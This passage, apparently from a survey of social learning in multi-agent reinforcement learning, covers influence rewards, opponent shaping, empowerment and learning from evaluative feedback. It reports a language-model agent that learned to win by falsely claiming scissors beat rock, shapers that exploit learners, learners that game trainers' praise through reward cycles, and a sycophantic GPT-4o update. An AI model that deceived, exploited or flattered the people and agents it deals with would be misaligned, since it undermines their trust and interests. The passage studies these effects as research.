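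The main experiments used two games, each played by five agents that earned 1 point for every apple they picked. In Cleanup, apples grow only if someone cleans a river, and an agent cannot pick apples while cleaning. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when there are more apples nearby, so greedy picking destroys the supply. In both games, each agent has an incentive to let the others do the cleaning or limit their picking, but the group earns more if its members cooperate.

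**Influence through actions.** In the first experiment, only some agents, the influencers, received the influence reward, which the researchers computed directly from the other agents' policies. The best results came with one influencer in Cleanup and three in Harvest. Agents that could see everyone's actions but had no influence reward did better than standard agents, and groups with influencers did better still.

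One influencer in Cleanup learned to move only when it was going for an apple. When it moved, agents with a different field of view could tell that an apple had appeared, and when it stood still, an agent at the river could tell that none had. Jaques and colleagues compare this to the waggle dance that bees use to tell each other where food is. The behaviour also fits the formula, because the influencer's movements varied with something useful for the others to know. However, this is a case study of a high-scoring run, so it does not show how often such signalling develops.

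**Influence through messages.** In the second experiment, each agent could also send one symbol per step to all the others. The influence reward trained only the choice of symbol, while rewards from the game alone trained the agents' movements. In Cleanup, the best setting trained the choice of symbol on the influence reward alone. Agents with the influence reward used their symbols more consistently, and when influence was high, one agent's symbol was clearly linked to another's next action. Without the influence reward, there was almost no such link. Influence was rare, exceeding an agent's own average in less than 10% of steps.

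**Influence with a learned model.** The first two experiments relied on access to the other agents' policies, which an agent outside a laboratory would not have. In the third, each agent estimated its influence using its own learned model of the others. The model was less reliable for agents out of view, so an agent earned influence reward only for agents it could see, which may also have encouraged agents to stay close together. Learning to predict the others helped somewhat even without the influence reward, but adding the reward helped more.

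The table shows the group's final total reward. The earlier method, inequity aversion, penalises agents whose rewards differ too much from the rest of the group's, so agents must be able to see one another's rewards.

| Method | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Standard agents | 89 | 485 |
| Inequity aversion | 275 | 750 |
| Influence through actions | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
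| Influence with a learned model | 392 | 588 |

Every version of the influence reward beat the standard agents in both games, but none beat inequity aversion in both. The learned model, the most realistic version, was best in Cleanup and the weakest of the three in Harvest.

A group's total also doesn't show how the apples are divided among the agents. In Harvest, the total rises if one agent never learns to pick apples, because one fewer agent is picking, so the researchers excluded such runs. Groups with influencers also stayed ahead when the researchers weighted the total by how equally the agents shared it. But when the researchers trained agents directly on the group's reward in Cleanup, every solution that scored more than 20 points left at least one agent with nothing.

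### Influence that harms

The main objection to the influence reward is that it is the same whether the influence helps or harms the other agent, because the formula contains j's probabilities but not j's reward. In the example with A and B, k earns 0.37 nats whether going left gains or loses j a point. A delivery robot that blocked the corridor on random mornings would have a lot of influence. Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026) make the same criticism in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*. Jaques and colleagues accept that influence through actions can be uncooperative, and that whether it leads to cooperation may depend on the task.

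They argue that messages are different. Nothing forces j to act on a message, and j's movements are trained only on rewards from the game. So j should learn to respond to k's messages only if they help j earn more reward, which means k can gain influence only by sending messages that help j.

Agents that were more influenced by messages tended to earn more reward. Across 100 combinations of settings and random seeds, the correlation was 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. This supports the argument but does not prove it, since a run in which training went well could produce both agents that respond to messages and high scores.

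Jaques and colleagues also note that their agents met repeatedly, so an agent that sent unreliable messages would lose its influence, but a lie might work in a single encounter. The argument also requires a listener that can learn to ignore unreliable messages, and it does not extend to physical actions, because a robot cannot ignore a blocked corridor.

### Empowerment

Jaques and colleagues describe their reward as a social form of *empowerment*, an older measure of how much control an agent has over its future. Shah and colleagues write the empowerment of an agent in state x₀ as

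E(x₀) = max I(Y; U | x₀),

where U is a sequence of the agent's actions, Y is the part of the future state that it wants to control, and the maximum is over all ways of choosing the actions. The influence reward measures the effect of an action that the agent took. Empowerment measures how much effect it *could* have, so an agent can have high empowerment while doing nothing.

Most earlier work on empowerment dealt with a single agent. Shah and colleagues extend empowerment to groups by treating each agent's actions as a signal to its own future and the other agents' actions as noise that interferes with that signal. An *egoistic* agent acts to increase its own empowerment, while an *altruistic* one acts to increase another agent's. Unlike the influence reward, this distinction specifies whose interests an agent serves.

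In one simulation, an elastic cord joined the tips of two pendulums, and each agent could turn only its own pendulum. When both agents were egoistic and one was much stronger, the stronger one usually swung upright and held the other down. When they were similarly strong, both could get upright. When one agent was altruistic, the other could get upright even if it had been too weak to do so with two egoistic agents.

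The second simulation was a flock of 125 agents that tended to align with their neighbours. Without empowerment, they all ended up moving in the same direction, and each lost most of its control over its own heading. Egoistic agents instead formed two streams moving in opposite directions. In a flock of 100 where all the other agents served a single leader, the leader moved against them, and they gave up their own freedom of direction to make this possible.

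Even altruistic empowerment therefore gives more options to an agent that somebody has to choose, which is not the same as helping everyone. These agents also calculated their actions from known equations of motion instead of learning them, so the results show which behaviour the objective favours but not whether an agent would learn it.

### Shaping how others learn

The influence reward is about what another agent does next. An agent can also try to affect what another agent *learns*, which researchers call *opponent shaping*, even when the agents are not rivals. The best-known method is LOLA, which Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced with the iterated prisoner's dilemma. Two agents repeatedly choose to cooperate or defect, and each receives these rewards:

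| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | −1 | −3 |
| Agent defects | 0 | −2 |

Defecting earns an agent 1 point more in that round, whatever the other agent does. But each agent earns 2 points more if the other cooperates, so both do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the parameters of the two agents' policies, and V₁ and V₂ their expected total rewards. An ordinary learner updates its policy by

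θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ∇₁V₁(θ₁, θ₂),

where ∇₁ gives the direction in which a change in θ₁ raises the reward fastest, and δ is the size of the step. This treats the other agent as fixed. A LOLA agent instead maximises V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), its reward after the other agent has taken one learning step of its own, Δθ₂ = η∇₂V₂(θ₁, θ₂), where η is the size of that step. Because Δθ₂ depends on θ₁, the LOLA agent can change what the other will learn. For small steps, this adds a term to its update:

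δη(∇₂V₁)ᵀ∇₁∇₂V₂.

The factor ∇₂V₁ describes which changes in the other agent's policy would benefit the LOLA agent, and ∇₁∇₂V₂ describes how the LOLA agent's policy changes the direction in which the other agent learns.

In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose agent 1 responds only to agent 2's last move, and its probability of cooperating is higher by p if agent 2 cooperated. When agent 2 cooperates, it loses 1 point now and gains 2p points on average in the next round. With the discount factor of 0.96 that Foerster and colleagues used, agent 2 does better by cooperating if 2 × 0.96 × p is more than 1, which means p must be above about 0.52. The extra term gives agent 1 a reason to raise p, because agent 2 then learns to cooperate. In the strategy known as *tit-for-tat*, an agent cooperates first and then copies the other's last move, so p is 1.

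LOLA agents learned to play this way. Over 50 training runs, pairs of ordinary learners averaged −1.98 per round, close to the score for constant defection, while pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06. The LOLA agents' behaviour matched tit-for-tat 81% of the time, compared with 21% for ordinary learners. Nobody had programmed the strategy in, and *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes the result as a spontaneous rediscovery. When a LOLA agent met an ordinary learner, it earned −1.28 and the ordinary learner −1.54. Both did better than ordinary learners paired with each other, so the agent being shaped also benefited in this case.

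Foerster and colleagues also tested a game in which agents collect red and blue coins. An agent gains 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2 points. Ordinary learners took coins of both colours indiscriminately. About 80% of the coins that LOLA agents took were their own colour, but this fell to about 60% when they had to infer the other agent's policy from its behaviour.

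LOLA looks only one learning step ahead and assumes that the other agent is an ordinary learner, which is false when both agents use LOLA. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant", because each agent acts as if it can shape the other without adapting in return, and tries to remove this inconsistency. Another successor, SOS, combines LOLA with a more stable rule, according to *LOQA* (2024).

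A different approach, Model-Free Opponent Shaping (M-FOS), requires no knowledge of how the other agent learns. It treats the other agent's whole course of learning as one long game. The other agent updates its policy after each episode, and the shaper tries to maximise its own total reward over many episodes. The shaper can therefore accept an early loss if this leads the other agent to learn behaviour that benefits the shaper later.

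More recent work shapes what other agents believe instead of the parameters of their policies. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) reports that this can improve behaviour in simple games with partly conflicting interests. In more complex games with hidden roles, the results depended heavily on technical details of the training. (An agent can also pay others to change their behaviour.)

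### Shaping language models

Language-model agents can also shape one another's learning, with harmful or beneficial results. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained pairs of agents based on Gemma 2, a small open model from Google. One agent updated its parameters after every episode of 20 rounds. The other, the shaper, updated only after five episodes and saw a running count of past outcomes, so it could learn how its behaviour affected the first agent's learning.

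In this version of the prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection earns each agent 1 point per round, and two ordinary learners ended up both defecting. When a shaper played an ordinary learner, the shaper earned 3.96 points per round and the learner 0.10, although the learner could have guaranteed itself at least 1 by always defecting. The shaper first cut its cooperation sharply, then held it steady long enough that the learner kept cooperating, and then slowly reduced it to almost nothing. An ordinary learner given a summary of outcomes from only the current episode did not learn to exploit its opponent in this way.

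The same method helped both agents in a stag hunt, a game in which two hunters do best if both go for a stag but each can safely catch a hare alone. Two ordinary learners settled on hares in 90% of runs, and the average reward was 1.30. With a shaper, both agents earned 3.96. When the researchers changed the shaper's rewards in the prisoner's dilemma so that mutual cooperation was best for it, the other agent earned 2.86 instead of 1. Whether shaping helped or harmed the other agent depended on the shaper's rewards. The experiments used two-action games and one small model, and the agents could not talk.

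Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, let agents talk in a game called Trust-and-Split. Each player receives a private hand of rock, paper or scissors. Each coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other player. The players exchange messages and then propose how to split the coins. They do best jointly if they reveal their hands honestly and give all the coins to the player who values them more. Models from several families, trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, revealed their hands honestly but then tried to take all the coins.

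One experiment challenges the argument that listeners can ignore unhelpful messages. The researchers trained an agent against GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, with its parameters fixed and its reasoning effort set to low. The agent learned to exploit this model, sometimes by claiming that scissors beat rock and that it therefore deserved the coins, and GPT-OSS-120B went along with this. Repeated interaction was not enough to protect the listener, even though the game had many rounds and both players saw each other's hands after every one. A stronger model would probably notice this lie, but any model with fixed parameters can learn to distrust a speaker only from what it sees during the conversation.

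Piche and colleagues then trained agents with Advantage Alignment, a form of opponent shaping that is cheap enough for language models. Ordinary training makes an action more or less likely according to its *advantage*, which is how much better it turned out than expected. Let A¹ₜ and A² ₜ be the advantages of step t for the learner and for the other agent. Advantage Alignment replaces A¹ₜ with

A¹ₜ + βγA²ₜ Σₖ﹤ₜ γᵗ⁻ᵏA¹ₖ,

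where β sets the strength of the shaping. The sum is positive if things have recently gone better than expected for the learner, and negative if they have gone worse. In the first case training favours actions that help the other agent, and in the second it favours actions that hurt it. The result resembles tit-for-tat. Training requires access to the other agent's advantages, but the finished agent does not.

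In Trust-and-Split, pairs of Advantage Alignment agents averaged 41.6 points per round, compared with 27.5 for greedy pairs. Pairs trained to maximise the sum of both players' rewards averaged 49.9, but against greedy agents they earned 17.5 while the greedy agents earned 50.6. Advantage Alignment agents held greedy agents to 30.0 and earned 26.2 themselves. When the researchers trained a new agent against a fixed Advantage Alignment agent, the new agent learned to cooperate. So a listener with fixed parameters can defend itself if it already punishes greed. The method is not yet reliable. Two of eight training runs ended in greedy play, and training failed in all three attempts with another model, Olmo 3.

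Agents may learn to cooperate without explicit shaping. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents with ordinary reinforcement learning on 100-round prisoner's dilemmas. Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against simple fixed strategies chosen at random. The agents did not know which kind of opponent they faced, so they had to work it out during the game and adapt. They learned to cooperate with each other, but they learned to defect when the researchers told them whom they were facing or removed the fixed strategies.

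Weis and colleagues explain this with further experiments. An agent that adapts during a game is open to *extortion*, because an opponent can make cooperation the agent's best response while keeping most of the gains. A new agent trained against such an adapting agent learned to extort it. When two extorting agents played each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation, and further training strengthened the effect. Influence was very harmful in the experiments by Garcia Segura and colleagues, where it was one-sided, but here it benefited both agents when both could exert it.

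This seems to conflict with Piche and colleagues' finding that ordinary reinforcement learning makes agents greedy. The choice of opponents may explain the difference. When Piche and colleagues trained agents without the shaping term against a store of their own earlier versions, the agents still became greedy, but those versions are much less varied than randomly chosen strategies. Weis and colleagues used small networks in a single game, so it is still unknown whether varied opponents would be enough for language models that negotiate in words.

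## Evaluative learning: using others' approval and disapproval

In evaluative learning, others judge what the learner has done instead of showing it what to do. The office manager does this with the green and red buttons. *Interactively Shaping Robot Behaviour with Unlabeled Human Instructions* (Najar, Sigaud and Chetouani, 2020) distinguishes instructions, which name the action to perform, from evaluative feedback, which indicates whether an action the robot has already performed was correct.

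Unlike the robot's fixed points scheme, a manager may stop giving feedback, change their mind or expect more of a robot that has improved.

An evaluator only has to judge how well a task is done, not perform it. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment in which a program that learned from people's ratings became better at the task than the people who rated it. However, disapproval does not show the learner which action would have been right, so it still has to find that out by trial and error.

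### Cobot

Cobot was a program in LambdaMOO, a text-based online world where users talked and acted by typing commands. Isbell, Shelton and colleagues report in *Cobot* what the program learned from its users between May and October 2000. Every few minutes, it chose one of nine actions. It could stay silent, change the subject in one of four ways, start one of two kinds of "roll call" (a word game in which users join in if they agree with a phrase), comment on the mood of the room, or introduce two users to each other. Users could type commands to reward or punish it. A hug also counted as a weak reward and a spank as a weak punishment.

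Cobot credited any feedback to the last of these actions. It also replied to users by fixed rules, and users sometimes rewarded these replies, so Cobot credited the reward to the wrong action.

Over five months, Cobot took 63,123 actions and received 3,171 rewards and punishments from 254 users. At most about one action in twenty received feedback. Of these users, 218 gave feedback 20 times or fewer, while User M gave it 594 times.

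Isbell and colleagues gave Cobot a separate value function for each user, and it acted on a mixture of the policies it had learned for whoever was in the room. They had three reasons:

- Different users wanted different things, so who was present mattered more than anything else about the situation.
- A single value function would have had to include the presence or absence of about 250 people in its state, which is far too much to learn from so little feedback.
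- Heavy trainers such as User M would have dominated a shared value function, even when they were away.

For most users, the learned policy stayed close to random, because they gave too little feedback or had no consistent preference. But Cobot learned the preferences of users who had clear ones. For User M, it chose roll calls with probability 0.99. For another dedicated trainer, User S, it chose comments on the mood of the room with probability 0.38, compared with 0.11 for a random choice. When User M came into the room, Cobot's behaviour shifted strongly towards roll calls.

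Even so, Cobot's average reward fell over the five months. In most reinforcement learning experiments, this would mean that the agent had failed to learn. Isbell and colleagues give two other explanations.

One is boredom. Users valued novelty, so something that amused them in May could irritate them by October. Isbell and colleagues base this mainly on their own experience of LambdaMOO and say that it is hard to quantify. A later paper, *Cobot in LambdaMOO* (Isbell, Kearns and colleagues, 2006), shows that new features attracted people. When Cobot began to report who interacted with whom, the share of events in the room directed at Cobot rose from 3 in 1,000 to more than 50 in 1,000. But interest stayed above its old level after each new feature, so this is only weak evidence for boredom.

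The other explanation is that users gave less feedback once they were satisfied. Users M and S both gave less feedback over time, counting rewards and punishments together, although Cobot had learned what they liked. If they had become dissatisfied, they would probably have punished it more. They may also have got tired of giving feedback.

Isbell and colleagues therefore measured success differently, by checking whether the learned policy ranked the nine actions in the same order as the user's feedback. For User M, the match was almost perfect. This shows that Cobot learned from the feedback, but not that User M still enjoyed roll calls in October, because the researchers used the same feedback to train and evaluate Cobot.

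### Reward or message?

Cobot treated feedback as reward. *Social is special* (Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017) argues that this is usually the wrong way to learn from an evaluator. Suppose a father praises his daughter for sharing her toys. If she treats the praise as a reward, she shares to get more praise. If she treats it as a message, she concludes that sharing is worth doing, perhaps because it leads to friendships she would want anyway.

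The argument has five steps:

1. Reward and value are different. Eating honey is rewarding in itself, while opening the jar has value because it leads to honey.
2. The values of connected actions constrain one another. It makes no sense to value opening the jar but not reaching into it, if the honey is the only reason to open it. Rewards have no such constraint, since ice cream can taste good and then make you sick.
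3. A teacher often knows which actions are valuable, and the learner would benefit from taking over that knowledge.
4. A learner that treats feedback as reward does not take it over. It works out which behaviour brings the most feedback. The teacher therefore has to make sure that the most rewarding behaviour is also the right one, and has to keep the rewards coming.
5. A learner that treats feedback as a message about value can adopt the teacher's estimate directly. It can keep that estimate when the teacher leaves, because silence does not contradict it. By step 2, it can also draw conclusions about actions that the teacher never mentioned.

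For example, a mother scolds her toddler for climbing onto a chair beside a counter with a knife on it. If the toddler understands that she is objecting to the whole plan, he can infer that he shouldn't reach for the knife either.

Ho and colleagues add that a learner can adopt what the teacher finds rewarding, which psychologists call *internalisation*. They cite an experiment in which children received stickers or praise for eating a vegetable they disliked. One month and three months after the rewards ended, these children still ate more of it than children who had only been exposed to it. This result is consistent with internalisation, but the children may instead have come to like the vegetable by eating more of it.

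Good arguments also support the reward view. It is simpler, because one mechanism explains learning both from criticism and from being pricked by thorns. Brain imaging shows that smiles and money activate similar regions. Trainers can teach a pigeon to peck a button by giving it food for each step toward that behavior, even if the pigeon doesn't understand what they want. Rewards can also motivate a learner that doesn't share the teacher's goals. A learner that looks for messages can find one that nobody intended, for example when a child takes classmates' laughter as approval without any reason to.

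Research on praise supports the message view, at least for people. *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues) reviews studies in which learners reacted well to praise and badly to criticism when they thought the teacher did not know their ability. When they thought the teacher did know it, the pattern reversed. This is hard to explain if praise is simply a reward. In *Punishment* (Sarin, Ho and colleagues), people thought a punishment that sent a clear message but caused the offender no loss would work as well as one that caused a loss.

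Evidence from other animals is less clear. They learn readily from rewards in their environment but rarely seem to teach one another with rewards. Ho and colleagues suggest that this is because they are worse than humans at inferring what a teacher means. In one of the closest cases, a female cowbird responds to a male's song with a wing stroke, and he then sings that song more often. However, Ho and colleagues accept that such teaching may just be hard to observe.

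The argument depends most on steps 3 and 4. Step 3 holds only if the teacher knows what is valuable and communicates it honestly. If the teacher is wrong, a learner that generalises from each message will spread the error. Step 4 is about practical difficulty, since Ho and colleagues agree that a computer program can avoid the problem by setting rewards for every possible step, though whether people can do so is a separate question.

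### How correct feedback can teach the wrong behaviour

Suppose the far office is three steps along the corridor. The manager gives the robot +1 for each step towards it, and the trip ends when the robot arrives. With a discount factor of 0.9, walking straight there is worth

1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71.

If stepping back costs nothing, the robot can instead alternate between stepping forward and stepping back forever. This earns +1 on every second step, which is worth

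1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + … = 1/(1 − 0.81) = 5.26.

The best policy is therefore never to deliver anything, even though the manager praised only steps in the right direction. This is a *positive reward cycle*, a sequence of actions that brings the learner back to where it started with a net gain in reward.

The manager can prevent this by deducting p points for each step back. The robot has the most to gain from stepping back when it is one step from the office. Going forward from there earns 1 point and ends the trip. Going back loses p points but lets the robot take two more rewarded steps, worth 0.9 × (1 + 0.9) = 1.71. Going forward is better only if 1 > 1.71 − p, so p must be more than 0.71. From the middle of the corridor, a penalty above 0.54 is enough, so a penalty above 0.71 makes going forward best from every state.

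A smaller penalty can fail in a way that is easy to miss. With a penalty of 0.6, the robot would walk almost all the way to the office and then go back and forth outside the door.

For a discount factor γ, the penalty for a backward step must exceed γ + γ² − 1. At γ = 0.5 this threshold is negative, so no penalty is needed. As γ approaches 1, the penalty must be almost as large as the reward for a step forward. Learners that give future rewards more weight are therefore more likely to exploit the manager's praise. The manager could instead leave backward steps unpunished, but the reward for the last step would then have to exceed 4.74.

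A real building has many more wrong turns, and the manager would need suitable feedback for all of them.

### How people teach

Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, tested whether people avoid such cycles. They asked 39 people to train virtual dogs on a nine-square grid to follow a path to a house and stay out of the garden. Participants watched 24 different dogs take one step each and responded on a scale from a mild electric shock (coded as −1) to a few treats (+1).

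The researchers then added up each participant's feedback for a six-step loop along part of the path and back through the garden. The total was positive for 36 of the 39 participants and averaged +1.20. Nearly all participants also said that a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to nothing at all. So they knew that a dog might accept punishment for the sake of later praise, but their feedback still gave it a net reward for walking the loop.

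The participants fell into two large groups of equal size. One group rewarded correct steps and punished incorrect ones, as the message view predicts. The other rewarded any step that stayed on the path, even if it led away from the house. Neither view predicted this second pattern. Perhaps these people wanted to teach the dog to stay on the path before teaching it where to go. A dog that maximised their rewards could keep walking back and forth along the path instead of going to the house.

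In a second experiment, 37 people trained a single dog over eight simulated days. Its behaviour improved according to a fixed script, and on the last day it walked the loop. The loop still earned +0.67 on average. But when Ho and colleagues later gave the dog seven perfect days before it walked the loop, the average was +0.19, not clearly different from zero. People reduce their rewards as a learner improves, which can remove some cycles. But they still rewarded correct steps along the path, so other cycles may have remained.

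The best evidence comes from three further experiments in which people trained algorithms that actually learned from their feedback. Each involved 180 people and six algorithms. Four algorithms maximised the feedback, and two used it to infer which behaviour the trainer wanted. All six generally learned to stay on the path, but only the two inferring algorithms consistently learned to enter the house. The four that maximised feedback tended to stay outside and receive praise.

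People did not solve this problem by cutting their rewards for steps along the path. In one experiment, they gave higher rewards to the maximisers that could plan ahead, which were also the hardest to train. The results were similar when the learner appeared as a four-year-old boy who had to stay off a white carpet.

Simulated trainers taught all six algorithms the task by giving a high reward for reaching the house and punishing steps back or into the garden. People failed with the maximisers because of how they gave feedback, not because the task was impossible.

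These experiments are good evidence about how people teach, but they do not show how people learn from feedback. The task was also very simple, and someone who trained a real dog for months might notice the problem and adapt.

### How algorithms interpret feedback

Researchers have built algorithms on at least four interpretations of the same signal.

| Method | What +1 means | What the learner does |
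|---|---|---|
| Feedback as reward | One point of reward | Maximises its discounted total |
| TAMER | The action is good, all things considered | Picks the action with the highest predicted feedback |
| Policy shaping | The action is probably the right one | Makes that action more likely |
| COACH | The action is better than the learner's usual behaviour | Shifts its policy towards that action |

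Knox and Stone introduced TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement) in 2009. The learner fits a function Ĥ(s, a) that predicts the feedback for action a in state s, and picks the action with the highest prediction. TAMER assumes that the trainer has already taken the action's consequences into account, so the learner does not add up future feedback. Ĥ therefore acts as a value, although Knox and Stone call it a reward. In the corridor, the prediction is +1 for a step forward and 0 for a step back, so the robot goes straight to the office.

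However, praise can make TAMER unlearn a correct behavior. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) used TAMER to train a small wheeled robot to stay still when it saw a ball, giving it many rewards in quick succession. They then trained it to move forward when it saw a cylinder. When both objects were present, the robot correctly stayed still, but after they gave it a single reward, it moved forward. That reward was smaller than the earlier ones combined, so it lowered the predicted feedback for staying still.

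In policy shaping, feedback is a label, "right" or "wrong", that may be mistaken. Suppose the trainer is correct with probability C, and Δ is the number of "right" labels for an action minus the number of "wrong" ones. Then the probability that the action is right is

C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ).

If C = 0.8, two "right" labels give a probability of 0.94. Adding one more "right" label and one "wrong" label leaves it unchanged. This method handles occasional mistakes well, but it assumes that mistakes are independent, which is false if most evaluators share a bias.

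### Judgements that depend on earlier behaviour

Both TAMER and policy shaping assume that the feedback for an action does not depend on how the learner usually behaves. MacGlashan and colleagues tested this by asking people to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing certain squares. They told each participant that the dog was "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and the dog behaved accordingly in the first two rounds. In the third round, every dog behaved the same way, avoiding the forbidden squares but taking a detour.

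On a scale from −50 to 50, the average feedback for the first step of that round was:

- 9.8 if the dog had been bad
- −18.3 if it had been alright
- −10.8 if it had been good

The same step therefore earned praise after bad behaviour and criticism after better behaviour. The difference between "alright" and "good" dogs was not statistically significant.

MacGlashan and colleagues conclude that feedback is closer to the *advantage* of an action,

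A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s),

where Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a and then following the current policy, and V(s) is the value of following that policy from the start. Suppose three routes are worth 1, 2 and 3 points. If the robot nearly always takes the worst route, the middle one has an advantage of about +1. Once it nearly always takes the best route, the middle one has an advantage of about −1. The advantage of the best route itself shrinks to 0 as the robot adopts it, which fits the way trainers reduce their praise.

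Their algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), adjusts the policy's parameters θ after each piece of feedback f by

Δθ = α · f · ∇log π(a | s; θ),

where α is the size of the step. This is the policy-gradient update that failed Ndousse's novices, with the trainer's feedback in place of later reward. It moves the policy towards a locally best one if the feedback matches the advantage. If the trainer is silent, f is 0 and the policy stays the same.

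The experiment only partly supports this interpretation. When an "alright" dog repeats its usual behaviour, the advantage is 0, but people gave feedback of −18.3. They seem to have punished dogs for failing to improve as well as for getting worse. The experiment shows that feedback depends on the learner's policy, but the advantage only approximates this dependence.

With COACH, a wheeled robot learned five behaviours from camera images, each in under two minutes. With TAMER, it learned only the three simpler ones. However, the sole trainer was one of the researchers, who knew what kind of feedback COACH needed.

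Najar and colleagues also predict that COACH could make an established habit hard to correct. In a common form of policy, punishing an action that the learner chooses 99% of the time has only a fiftieth of the effect it would have at 50%. MacGlashan's robot used a variant that avoids this problem.

The form of feedback also changes as a learner improves. In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2020), 104 pairs of people played a game in which one player collected coloured shapes without knowing their values, and the other, who knew them, sent advice. At first, teachers often described the values, for example by saying that yellow objects were bad. As the learners' scores rose, the teachers shifted to simple judgements such as "good job", but they went back to describing when scores dropped on one difficult level. An algorithm that accepts only ratings therefore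 cannot use the descriptions that people tend to give beginners.

### Silence and drift

An honest evaluator who knows exactly what they want can still mislead the learner by not giving feedback. Suppose the delivery robot keeps an estimate Q of the feedback for each turn and updates it by Q ← Q + 0.2 × (f − Q), where f is the feedback it receives. After many presses of the green button, its estimate for turning right is 1, while its estimate for turning left is 0.4. The manager is satisfied and stops pressing the button. If the robot records each missing press as f = 0, its estimate for turning right falls to 0.8, 0.64, 0.51, 0.41 and then 0.33 over five trips, so it starts turning left.

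Ignoring silence prevents this, but it also throws away information. Suppose a manager comments on 20% of correct trips and 90% of wrong ones. Silence is then eight times as likely after a correct trip (80%) as after a wrong one (10%), so it is evidence that the robot did the right thing. If the manager mostly praises and rarely criticises, silence suggests a mistake. SABL, another algorithm from the same period, can estimate how often a trainer comments on right and wrong actions and interpret silence accordingly. This still fails if the manager has left and the robot does not know.

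Drift is a change in what the evaluator wants, as when Cobot's users tired of a joke. It can produce the same feedback as a rising standard. If the manager used to praise deliveries to the near office and now criticises them, the near office may no longer need deliveries, or the manager may think the robot is ready for the far one. In the second case, the near office is still a good choice if the corridor is blocked.

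The remedies for drift and silence also conflict. To keep up with changing preferences, a learner should forget old feedback quickly. But if its evaluator has stopped giving feedback because the learner is doing well, the old feedback is the best information the learner has.

### Feedback for language models

TAMER, policy shaping and COACH are now mostly of historical interest. Researchers designed them for one person training one agent in real time, whereas RLHF relies on large collections of comparisons. A common alternative to RLHF, direct preference optimisation, adjusts the language model to fit the comparisons without a separate reward model.

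In 2025 and 2026, developers combined several sources of feedback, much of it from AI evaluators. Typically, a language model uses written principles or criteria to score an output or pick the better of two. For example, Moonshot AI had its Kimi K2 model (2025) judge its own answers against written criteria on tasks where no program could check the result.

Users also act as evaluators. In April 2025, OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signal for a GPT-4o update. It soon withdrew the update because the model had become sycophantic. A user who gives no rating is as hard to interpret as a silent user in LambdaMOO.

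For mathematics and code, developers often use programs that check the answer or run tests. This is closer to environmental reward, because a fixed rule determines the score.

These methods avoid some of the older problems. When an evaluator compares two outputs side by side, a higher standard applies to both, so the feedback depends less on how good the model was before. An AI evaluator does not get bored, and it can score every output it receives. If its parameters and instructions stay the same, its standards don't drift during training, though people's wishes can still change.

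Reward cycles are also less likely when the model receives a single score for a complete answer, because it cannot be rewarded twice for the same progress. They can return if developers score each reasoning step and add up the scores. The model can then get a higher total by adding steps that look useful, much as the dogs earned praise by pacing along the path.

RLHF combines the two views that Ho and colleagues contrast. Fitting the reward model treats people's comparisons as messages about what they want. Reinforcement learning then treats the reward model's scores as reward to maximise, so the language model can learn to exploit any error in the reward model's estimate of what people want.

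## Where each kind sits relative to multi-agent reinforcement learning

The three kinds of social learning relate differently to multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL), because each requires something different of the other agent.

Observational learning needs only a record of behaviour. The delivery robot could learn from last year's log of another robot's trips, even if that robot no longer exists. The setting becomes multi-agent when both robots act in the same environment, since each can then interfere with the other.

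Social influence needs another agent that responds, so it is multi-agent by nature. The influence reward only requires the other agent to respond, while opponent shaping requires it to learn.

The judgements in evaluative learning can come from a fixed critic, such as the reward model in RLHF, whose parameters usually stay the same while the language model trains on its scores. They can also come from an agent with its own goals, such as an office manager whose bonus depends on where the robot delivers.

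### The Social MDP and the Markov game

Ghasemi and Crowley treat the evaluators mainly as critics. They define a Social MDP as ⟨S, A, P, R*, E, γ⟩:

- S, A, P and γ are the states, actions, transitions and discount factor of an ordinary MDP.
- R*(s, a) is the latent reward, which the learner does not see during training.
- E = {e₁, …, e_M} is the set of M evaluators.

At each step, the learner receives one score from each evaluator. The score from evaluator m is

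r⁽ᵐ⁾ = R*(s, a) + bₘ(s, a) + ε⁽ᵐ⁾,

where bₘ is the evaluator's systematic bias and ε⁽ᵐ⁾ is random noise that averages zero.

Suppose a delivery to the far office is worth 3 points and a delivery to the near office is worth 1. An unbiased evaluator gives average scores of 3 and 1. An evaluator who works in the near office and adds 4 points to every delivery there gives average scores of 3 and 5. Averaging many of this evaluator's scores reduces the noise but does not remove the extra 4 points.

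Ghasemi and Crowley distinguish three types of evaluator, including truthful and adversarial ones. A truthful evaluator's bias, bₘ, is close to 0. An adversarial evaluator's bias is about −C · R*, so its average score is (1 − C) · R*. If C is 0.5, the delivery to the far office scores 1.5 and the delivery to the near office scores 0.5, so the robot still prefers the far office. If C is 2, they score −3 and −1, and the robot prefers the near office. An adversarial evaluator reverses the ranking only if C is greater than 1.

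A sycophantic evaluator's bias is proportional to the learner's policy π, so it gives higher scores to actions the learner already tends to take. This doesn't quite fit the formula, in which the bias depends only on the state and the action. If the robot changes its habits, the evaluator will score the same delivery differently.

The table compares the Social MDP with a Markov game.

| | Markov game | Social MDP |
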